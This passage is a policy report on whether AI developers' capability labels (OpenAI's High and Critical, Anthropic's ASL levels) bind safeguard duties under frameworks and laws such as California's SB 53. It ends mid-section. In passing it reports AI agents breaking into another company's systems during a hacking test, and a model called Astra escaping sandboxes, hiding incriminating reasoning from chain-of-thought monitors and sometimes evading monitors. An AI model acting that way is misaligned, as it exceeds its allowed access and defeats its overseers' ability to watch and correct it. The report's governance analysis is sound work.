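# Whether Capability Labels Assigned by AI Developers Can Bind Safeguard Obligations

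## What capability labels are and what it means for one to bind

Companies that build the most capable AI models sort them by how much harm their abilities could do. OpenAI uses the categories "High" and "Critical", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own. Each company sets out its scheme in a frontier framework, a public document in which it describes dangerous abilities in advance and promises protections for any model that turns out to have them. A capability label is the category a model gets in one domain, such as "High" in cybersecurity. A safeguard duty is anything the company must do because of the label, such as adding a second layer of protection, running a test or telling an authority.

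The company that owes these duties also writes the definitions, runs most of the tests and picks the label, so a label may not be able to hold the company to anything. People who argue about this often mean different things by "bind".

Every such scheme rests on an if-then commitment that if a model can do X, the developer will have protection Y in place before it goes further. Such commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when or whether X will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman have proposed that all developers show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one yardstick. But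 an if-then commitment takes effect only when somebody decides that its condition has been met, and most of the problems start with that decision.

### From threshold to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Cybersecurity is the easiest to follow from start to finish.

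A capability label begins with a capability threshold, which is a written description of an ability. A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. It crosses the much higher Critical threshold if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a broad goal. In general, OpenAI treats an ability as High if it significantly worsens existing dangers and as Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. Both levels concern harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured,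 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI then runs automated tests on each covered model before release. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best tooling available, to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. It can also order "deep dives", such as attacks by expert testers, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators.

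The scores go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, which weighs them with everything else it knows, including how far it trusts the tests. The committee can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive first. Its formal finding is the determination, and the label follows from it. A label is precautionary when OpenAI assigns it because it cannot rule out a crossing, rather than because it has proof of one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company published in May 2026, describes treating models as over a threshold for this reason, even with no direct evidence of a crossing.

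The committee then recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to release the model and how much remaining risk to accept. The same person appoints the committee's members and can act without the committee. OpenAI says in the framework's appendix that the committee has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions and the board may reverse them, but no outsider has a vote at any point.

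A High label matters mostly at release. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. Security controls, which limit who can reach the model and make it harder to steal, apply earlier, while the model is still in development. The details differ by domain:

- In biology and chemistry, High calls for security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before external release.
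- In cybersecurity, High calls for both of those and also for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it on a large scale in-house, in wording that later became a matter of dispute.
- In AI self-improvement, High calls for security controls alone.

In all three domains, a Critical label requires OpenAI to halt further development, regardless of its release plans, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 document does not contain such a standard, and its appendix on safeguards covers only High. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

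### The first Critical label

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in development. The label was precautionary. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while work that met them continued. It also monitored all uses in which the model acts through tools, including during training and evaluation.

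The full determination came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which Astra escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying machine, and in which it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. OpenAI says the label required protection against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development as well as before release. For the model's own actions, it wanted rapid detection and containment as "a second layer of defense" behind good alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends). OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later with the Critical label attached (*Safety overview*, 2026).

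OpenAI can argue that it kept its own halt rule because it specified stricter controls in August and let only the work that met them continue. A critic can answer that the rule requires a halt until a Critical standard exists, and that some Astra work continued while the company was still developing the standard. Either reading is consistent with the framework's text, which leaves the content of the Critical standard to OpenAI. Readers have to piece together what "Critical" required in August 2026 from the company's blog posts of that month and the next.

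### Which frameworks are in force

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The month before, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted the same day as the Axios article, that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would "evolve" the document.

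OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its April 2025 Preparedness Framework by 1 December 2026. When it announced the Critical determination in September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to that version. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices. These include safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. By 18 November OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each step from research to in-house use to public release, and adds that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That is looser than the 2025 text, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope. But the phrase may only be careless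 drafting, and a blog post does not amend the framework. The April 2025 version therefore still stands, alongside a growing set of practices that OpenAI has described but not yet codified.

The Frontier Governance Framework does not replace the Preparedness Framework either. OpenAI wrote the newer document to meet legal requirements, including California's SB 53, and on publishing it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document sorts models into Tiers 1 to 3. For cyber offence, Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, and Tier 2 includes most of the High threshold. The harms it covers start much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The tiers come with no list of safeguards. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level,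 and judges that level itself. It is slightly odd that OpenAI attaches more specific duties to the labels in the document it wrote for its own purposes than to the similar categories in the one it wrote for regulators.

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Framework | Labels | Who assigns them | What they trigger | Who may change the framework |
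| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High and Critical, in three domains | Safety Advisory Group assesses; chief executive or delegate has the last word | High: security controls during development and, in two domains, further safeguards. Critical: a halt until a Critical standard exists, then safeguards during development too | Chief executive or delegate, on the group's recommendation; board may reverse |
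| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Tiers 1 to 3 for cyber, weapons and loss of control | OpenAI, on a judgement of all the evidence | No fixed list; no deployment while remaining risk is above an acceptable level | Legal department runs the process; two boards oversee material changes; changelog within 30 days |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten February 2026) | AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-3 | Anthropic | Before the rewrite, a set of safeguards for each level; since then, chiefly risk reports and safety roadmaps | Anthropic |
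| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Levels, by type of risk | Google DeepMind | Security measures, and review of a safety case before release | Google DeepMind |

Companies use the same terms differently. Google DeepMind calls any of its thresholds a "Critical Capability Level," whereas OpenAI uses "Critical" only for the higher of its two. In every row, the developer assigns the label (third column) and can rewrite the document that defines it (last column).

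### Three meanings of "bind"

A label can bind in three senses. The duty attached to it can be enforceable, meaning that someone outside the company, such as a state attorney general or a customer with a contract, can make the developer perform it or pay for failing to. The duty can be automatic, meaning that once the label is assigned, the developer has no further choice about what it must do. Or the label can be effective, meaning that it changes how the developer behaves.

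A developer can assign a capability label without the label binding it to any duty. Suppose a developer has only one label, Red, and one kind of duty, monitoring.

Suppose a law lets the state fine a developer for departing from its framework, and the framework requires a Red model to have whatever monitoring the chief executive finds adequate. The chief executive finds the monitor already running on every model adequate. The duty is enforceable, since the state could fine the developer if the chief executive had made no finding. But the Red label left the choice of monitoring open and did not change how the model is monitored.

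Suppose instead that there is no law, and the rule now requires two monitors on every Red model, without exception. The duty follows automatically from the label, but nobody outside the developer can enforce it. The label again changes nothing, because all the developer's models already run two monitors.

Finally, a label can be effective with no law or rule behind it. The engineers might hear that a model is Red, get worried, and add a second monitor that they would otherwise have left out.

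Astra is a real case close to that last one. By August 2026 OpenAI required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitors. The framework contains no such measure for Critical models, so the duty was not automatic. The evidence that the label had an effect is decent, but it comes entirely from OpenAI, which was also tightening its controls for another reason at the time. For example, the company attributes its two-week pause in some frontier training to the Hugging Face break-in.

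The duties in the Preparedness Framework are less automatic than the word "require" suggests. After a High determination, the Safety Advisory Group must still judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the chief executive can accept whatever risk remains. The framework also has a relative clause, a term that lets a developer lower its safeguards because of what competitors do. If another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the competitor. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance and concludes that the document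 "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour, for which the appendix offers examples that OpenAI warns readers not to treat as a checklist. The criticism is less fair to the security controls, for which OpenAI lists practices that it "will require" of High models, such as multi-factor authentication and regular independent audits.

### Redundancy, testing and notification

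Whether a label binds also depends on which duty it is supposed to impose on the developer. This report uses three kinds of duty as test cases, and the Preparedness Framework treats them quite differently.

Redundancy means having more than one protection, so that harm does not follow when one fails. OpenAI explicitly requires it in the security controls for High models, which must include multiple overlapping barriers. The 2025 text sets a weaker requirement for safeguards against malicious users and misbehaving models. OpenAI can address each route to harm with "one or more" of several arguments, such as that the model refuses dangerous requests or that monitors catch misuse in time. On a plain reading, one good argument is enough. OpenAI set the requirement of a second layer for Astra in its post of 1 September, not in the framework.

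An outsider would also find redundancy hard to check, because counting layers reveals little about whether they work, and a layer can become weaker from one model to the next. Astra's monitors read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there, and that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. Those were adversarial tests, however, and in other evaluations Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did.

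A capability label can trigger tests of a model's safeguards but not tests of its capabilities, which come before the label. OpenAI runs capability tests on any new deployment that could plausibly cross a threshold its existing safeguards do not already cover. For a High model, OpenAI must assess how well its safeguards work before releasing the model. It has more discretion over outside testing, which it will arrange if it deems that a deployment warrants it and if good outside testing is available. It "may" seek such testing in particular for models above High.

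Notification means telling a regulator, a customer or the public. It is the easiest duty to verify, because one can check whether the message arrived, but OpenAI's labels do less to create it than any other duty. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company publishes its results for major deployments and adds information about safeguards for a model above High. The framework does not oblige it to tell a government that a model still in development has crossed a threshold, even the Critical one. OpenAI did announce its suspicion about Astra within a day of forming it, and said it would work with government agencies on testing. It gave transparency as its reason for the announcement and cited no duty. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes reporting to authorities, but an incident triggers that reporting, whatever the model's tier.

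There are four views on whether capability labels can or should bind developers. Some people think the law can hold a developer to its own label, because a company that publishes a framework under a statute can be held accountable for departing from it. Sceptics reply that a developer cannot be bound by a label it controls, since it can withhold the label, read the duty narrowly or rewrite the framework. Others would keep the labels but have someone outside the company assign or at least check them. A fourth group doubts that any single label should determine the safeguards, because the danger also depends on who can use the model, what it has access to and how well it behaves.

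## The view that law can hold a developer to its own label

A developer knows its own model better than any regulator does because it trained the model and ran the tests. It has also usually thought harder than anyone else about which protections would work. Outsiders mostly lack a way to make it act on that knowledge. People who think the law can bind a developer to its label want the legislature to add only that, through a statute requiring the company to do what it has published. The company would still write its own thresholds and safeguards. When it labeled a model High, it would take on a legal duty without any official having to decide what High means.

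Holding a developer to its own label has practical advantages over a statute that lists dangerous abilities. Legislators would struggle to keep such a list current, while a company can revise its thresholds in weeks. Courts are better at comparing what a company did with what it promised than at judging whether a model is safe. The developer also has little ground for calling the standard unreasonable, because it wrote the standard.

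California's SB 53 is the main example. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to design a new approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In SB 53, the legislators found that the major developers had already voluntarily made frontier frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public, so they decided to make the practice compulsory.

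### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

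The statute defines the harm it is concerned with. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
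- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

But the statute does not specify which abilities make such an incident likely enough to matter. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

The developer fills the gap with its own framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, three of which bear directly on labels. The first is how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute allows several tiers of threshold, which fits a scheme like High and Critical. The second is how it applies mitigations based on those assessments, and the third is how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The statute sets no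 minimum for any of this. A framework with a single, very high threshold would seem to satisfy it, as long as the developer described the threshold.

The framework has legal force because a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it, and the penalty section lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, but it covers only statements. If a company honestly and reasonably but mistakenly believed that it had a safeguard its framework required, it would not be liable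 for saying so, but it would still have failed to comply with its framework.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, the statute sets no test for the justification, and nothing prevents the developer from weakening the framework.

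The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The text does not specify how to count violations. A company that leaves out a safeguard for 90 days might have committed one violation or 90. The penalty section also does not provide for a court order requiring the company to install the missing safeguard.

Proving a breach from outside the company could be difficult, but the legislature gave the state some help. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them. Developers can black out parts of the documents they publish, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must keep the full text for five years.

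### What this means for OpenAI's labels

It is not entirely clear which document SB 53 holds OpenAI to. The Preparedness Framework contains the specific duties for High and Critical models, but OpenAI wrote the later Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53 and other laws. If only the later document is OpenAI's "frontier AI framework" under the statute, breaking a promise the Preparedness Framework makes about a High model does not breach the duty to comply. The state has a good argument that the Preparedness Framework qualifies, because the statute defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the document fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it.

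A second doubt is specific to cybersecurity. SB 53 treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while OpenAI's High label is partly about how much a model could help human hackers. OpenAI could argue that the statute doesn't cover its safeguards against those hackers. The state could reply that the statute requires OpenAI to comply with its whole framework. The statute's wording supports the state slightly better, since it makes no exception for parts of the framework.

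If SB 53 covers the Preparedness Framework, it makes only some of OpenAI's promises of redundancy enforceable. OpenAI would be in breach if it protected a High model with only one security barrier, because the framework calls for several. But the duty to comply excludes blog posts, so it does not cover the second layer of defence that OpenAI required for Astra. Falsely claiming to have built that layer could still be a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

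Testing and notification duties depend less on the label. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use. These duties, and a separate duty to report serious incidents, apply equally to unlabelled models and those labelled Critical.

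### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the amendments she signed the following March, which brought the act into line with California's SB 53. Much of the amending bill, in the New York State Senate's copy, repeats SB 53 almost word for word.

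| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | The same, for models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
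| Material changes | Publish with a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Penalty ceiling | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general; the act creates no right for private parties to sue |
| Power to add rules | Narrow: the state may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own | An office in the Department of Financial Services may make rules to implement the act and consider new reporting and publication duties |

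The words "in detail" let New York argue that a framework is itself deficient if it promises only "appropriate" safeguards for a High model. That argument would be harder to make in California. The new office might also use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail is enough. It is much less clear that it could set a threshold or choose a safeguard, because the extra requirements the act mentions all concern reporting and publishing. Developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years, but the statement covers owners and contact details, not labels.

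New York may find out about fewer breaches than California. Its final act omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's legislators also dropped an audit requirement. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required annual outside audits of compliance from 2030.

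### False statements and consumer-protection law

A state can sue a company for a false safety claim under consumer-protection statutes, without a law about AI. These statutes forbid businesses to mislead the public, and a claim about safeguards can mislead people as much as a claim about price. The state has to show that the company misled people about a safeguard, but not that the company had a duty to install it.

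California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's attorney general relied on it when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges, among other things, that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state seeks court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, under a similar statute and for fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

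The penalties per violation are much smaller than SB 53's. It would take 400 violations at $2,500 each to reach $1 million. But a court can do more under the older law. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) quotes Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, who thinks the case could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. He also thinks a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards. The attorney general might be able to get the same kind of order for a broken framework promise, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. He could argue that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, though a court would have to accept that argument.

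Under misrepresentation law alone, a company can protect itself by saying very little, because a claim like "We take security seriously" is hard to prove false. SB 53 limits that option by requiring large developers to publish their thresholds and mitigations.

### A missing safeguard

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue has this rule in its framework: "We will not release a model labelled High in cybersecurity until a monitor screens every conversation for attempted hacking." The company labels a new model High and releases it in California without the monitor.

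The company has breached section 22757.12(a) of the state's Business and Professions Code, which contains the duty to comply. To win a penalty under section 22757.15, the attorney general would have to prove that:

1. the company is a large frontier developer;
2. the rule is part of its frontier AI framework;
3. the company labelled the model High;
4. the rule required the monitor at release;
5. the monitor was missing.

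The company's accounts and publications should settle the first three points. The fourth is easy to prove here because the rule is so blunt, but it would be much harder if the rule called for "suitable monitoring where warranted". Proving the fifth might take a whistleblower or a subpoena. The view is strongest in a case like this, because the text does not require the attorney general to prove that anyone was hurt, that the model was dangerous or that the company meant to break its rule. The first alleged breach of SB 53 also concerns the safeguards that go with a High label. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, raised it against OpenAI in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

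The fines are small relative to revenue. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of the company's annual revenue, about what it takes in every 26 minutes. If it also claimed in its release documents that the monitor was running, that could be a second violation, with a fine of up to another $1 million. Even for the smallest company that the main duties cover, with annual revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of that, or less than a day's revenue. Safeguards can cost far more. The extra computing power that OpenAI uses to monitor Astra almost certainly costs more than $1 million. A company that cared only about the fine would often do better to pay it. But companies also have to weigh bad publicity, lost customers and the chance of a court order, which probably matter more.

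### If the company changes the rule or withholds the label

If the company deletes the rule the day before release, the model complies with the framework as it then stands. The company has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, so on a plain reading the model could be on sale for almost a month before anyone outside the company knew the rule was gone. The attorney general could argue that an unpublished framework does not count, because the statute requires the developer to publish the framework it complies with. That argument is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the 30-day allowance. The company would also have to publish a summary at release of what it had done to fulfil its framework, and could not imply in it that the old rule still applied.

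The attorney general might do better to look at how the company made the change. A framework must describe how the developer revises it, and the duty to comply also covers that part. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, two boards oversee material changes. If an executive cut a safeguard without telling either board, the company could be in breach even if the new text was lawful. A developer can protect itself by adopting a simpler amendment process.

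Suppose instead that the rule stays, but the company never labels the model High. The company then has no duty to have a monitor, and the attorney general's options depend on why there is no label. If the company skipped tests it had promised in its framework, it failed to comply with that framework. If it ran the tests, privately concluded that the model was High and told the public otherwise, it made a misleading statement. If it ran the tests and made an honest and reasonable mistake, it has probably violated nothing, even though the model is on sale without the monitor.

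The wording of the rule matters a great deal in that last case. If the rule covers any model that "can automate attacks on well-defended targets", a court can decide for itself whether a model can, but if it covers any model that "we determine" can do so, the court can check little except whether the company made the determination properly. OpenAI's scheme is the second kind, because its labels follow from a formal finding by its own committee.

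SB 53 therefore enforces only the current version of the framework, and the company decides what that version says. This is enough to stop a developer from advertising one set of safeguards and using another. It does not guarantee that a High model will have any particular protection next year, or that the next model with the same abilities will get the same label.

### Whether publication makes up for this

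Defenders can concede all of that and reply that a company will find it hard to weaken its promises in public, because it has to publish the weaker text and give a reason for it. A false reason could itself be a misleading statement. Employees, customers and legislators can then respond, and if someone is later harmed, a plaintiff could use the justification as evidence that the company knew what it was giving up. This reply also fits what the law's backers hoped for. The legislature stated its aim as "to create more transparency", and *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that supporters see the law as a critical first step.

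Publication has some value, as the reply says, but the record so far gives only modest support to the idea that it stops developers from weakening their frameworks. Anthropic moved away from set safeguards for each level only a month after SB 53 took effect. SB 53 does not forbid such a change, and Anthropic did not reverse it once it was public. Outsiders could also scrutinise frameworks before the statute existed. AI Lab Watch could criticise OpenAI's 2025 rewrite because OpenAI had published it voluntarily. The statute adds most when a developer would otherwise publish nothing or edit its promises without saying so.

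The right to black out passages also limits what outsiders can see. If a company weakened a safeguard in a passage it had blacked out for security reasons, they would see only its general description of what it had redacted and why.

Publication is probably most effective at deterring a company from dropping a rule the day before it would apply, because the timing alone would look terrible. It is likely to be much less effective at stopping a company from loosening its framework a little at each annual review, with a plausible reason every time.

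## The view that a developer cannot be bound by a label it controls

SB 53 can hold a company to the text of its framework on a given day. Sceptics object that the company still controls whether that text requires any safeguards. It writes the thresholds, chooses the tests, decides whether a model meets the thresholds and can amend the framework. It can use any of these powers to avoid a safeguard duty without breaking a rule, which leaves an attorney general with no violation to sue over.

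*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the term "self-referential opacity" for an arrangement in which the party under oversight also designs, runs and interprets the oversight. Rost contrasts this with ordinary secrecy. For example, COMPAS is a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and its maker keeps the method secret. If the maker had to disclose the method, any statistician could judge it. AI companies already publish their frameworks, but no one outside a company has the power to tell it that it got its own label wrong, so in Rost's view more disclosure would not help much.

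### Four ways to avoid a duty

A developer can write its thresholds so that its models do not cross them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes a suggestive case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without them. The draft was not a commitment, and the order of events does not prove why xAI removed the thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, the final framework set the limit at answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares companies' safety practices. That limit measures how often a model refuses, not what it can do, so a model that could help build a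 weapon stays within the limit as long as it nearly always declines.

A developer can also leave the threshold unchanged but test for it poorly. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) admits in the policy's public change log that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it considered better. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and counted the weak testing as falling short of its policy, so this is not a clear example of avoiding a duty within the rules. But the testing could only fall short because the policy was fairly specific. The Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping from thresholds to particular tests in either Anthropic's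 2025 framework or OpenAI's, and a company that names no tests can choose weak ones without breaking any promise.

Even if the tests are good, the developer decides what the results mean. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If it had, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model that pursues its own goals and explaining how it had dealt with them. Anthropic conceded that ruling out the threshold now takes assessments "more subjective than we would like". An outsider can't easily tell whether such a judgement is careful or just convenient. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The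 report covered much of what the label would have required.

The last way is to change the framework. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3. It removed that promise in October 2024. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic launched its first ASL-3 model in May 2025, it had written capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the "warning sign evaluations" it had originally promised with them. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and disputed that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose a change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. That procedure probably stops careless changes, but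 everyone in it is part of Anthropic's own governance.

Of the four, weak testing is the one that SB 53 handles best, and only if the framework promises particular tests.

### What the studies of frameworks found

Stelling and colleagues did the most detailed comparison, for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with each criterion scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

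Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18% and the lowest score was 8%. A framework that adopted the best practice found for each criterion would score 54%. These totals look worse than they are because the criteria describe what industries with decades of practice do, and Stelling and colleagues chose them as an aspiration.

Stelling and colleagues' findings on wording matter more here than their totals. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. The study scored these phrases lower than firm commitments, because a company that says it "may" do something keeps its word whether or not it does it. It also found that two companies had softened their language. xAI's February draft committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain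 cases, but by August the company "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example. The next version referred only to "historical rates". The earlier example was more specific, so people who disagreed about whether a doubling had happened would at least be applying the same test.

Hardly any framework sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as requiring that attempts to trick a model into misbehaving succeed less than 1% of the time. No company scored above 10% for setting such targets. The frameworks do much better on procedure, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for setting out how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model.

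The study also bears on redundancy, testing and notification:

- Anthropic's 2025 standard for releasing an ASL-3 model called for "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection. In October 2024 Anthropic had described four planned layers, from access controls to rapid repair of newly found tricks, but called the description "non-binding". The duty was to have layers, not to have those four.
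- No company promised to let outside evaluators publish what they find without interference. All twelve scored 0%.
- Anthropic promised in the same policy to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. OpenAI has no such duty in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind only "aims" to inform governments.

The notification promise is a counterexample to the strongest sceptical claims. Once Anthropic had assigned a category, the promise followed directly from it and left little room for judgement. But it depended on Anthropic assigning the category, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained the promise.

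The Future of Life Institute compares companies' texts with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It finds no public framework from three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). It describes Anthropic's ASL-3 release measures as high-level outcomes without measurable protocols, and OpenAI's safeguards as "only illustrative examples". It is too harsh on OpenAI's security controls, which Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI credit for.

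Rost rates six oversight arrangements on six criteria from political theory, such as whether anyone can impose consequences and whether affected people can contest a decision. Voluntary commitments by AI companies fail four of the criteria and are "strained" on the other two. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI is strained on one and fails none.

Rost alone assigned the ratings and also devised the framework behind them. Rost acknowledges that the companies may have rated poorly because their commitments are voluntary or because their systems are unusually hard to oversee, and that the paper can't separate the two explanations. The accountability rating also looks out of date. Rost fails the companies partly on the grounds that nobody can impose consequences on them, and credits SB 53 only with incident reporting, but the law also lets California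 fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. The failing rating would be fairer if it covered only how a company writes and amends that framework, since outsiders have no say in that.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Companies have a sensible reason to want a relative clause, which lets them do less when a competitor does less. If a hacker whom one company turns away can get the same help from another, the first company loses customers by being strict and protects nobody. Stelling and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage for this reason.

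The clauses work in different ways:

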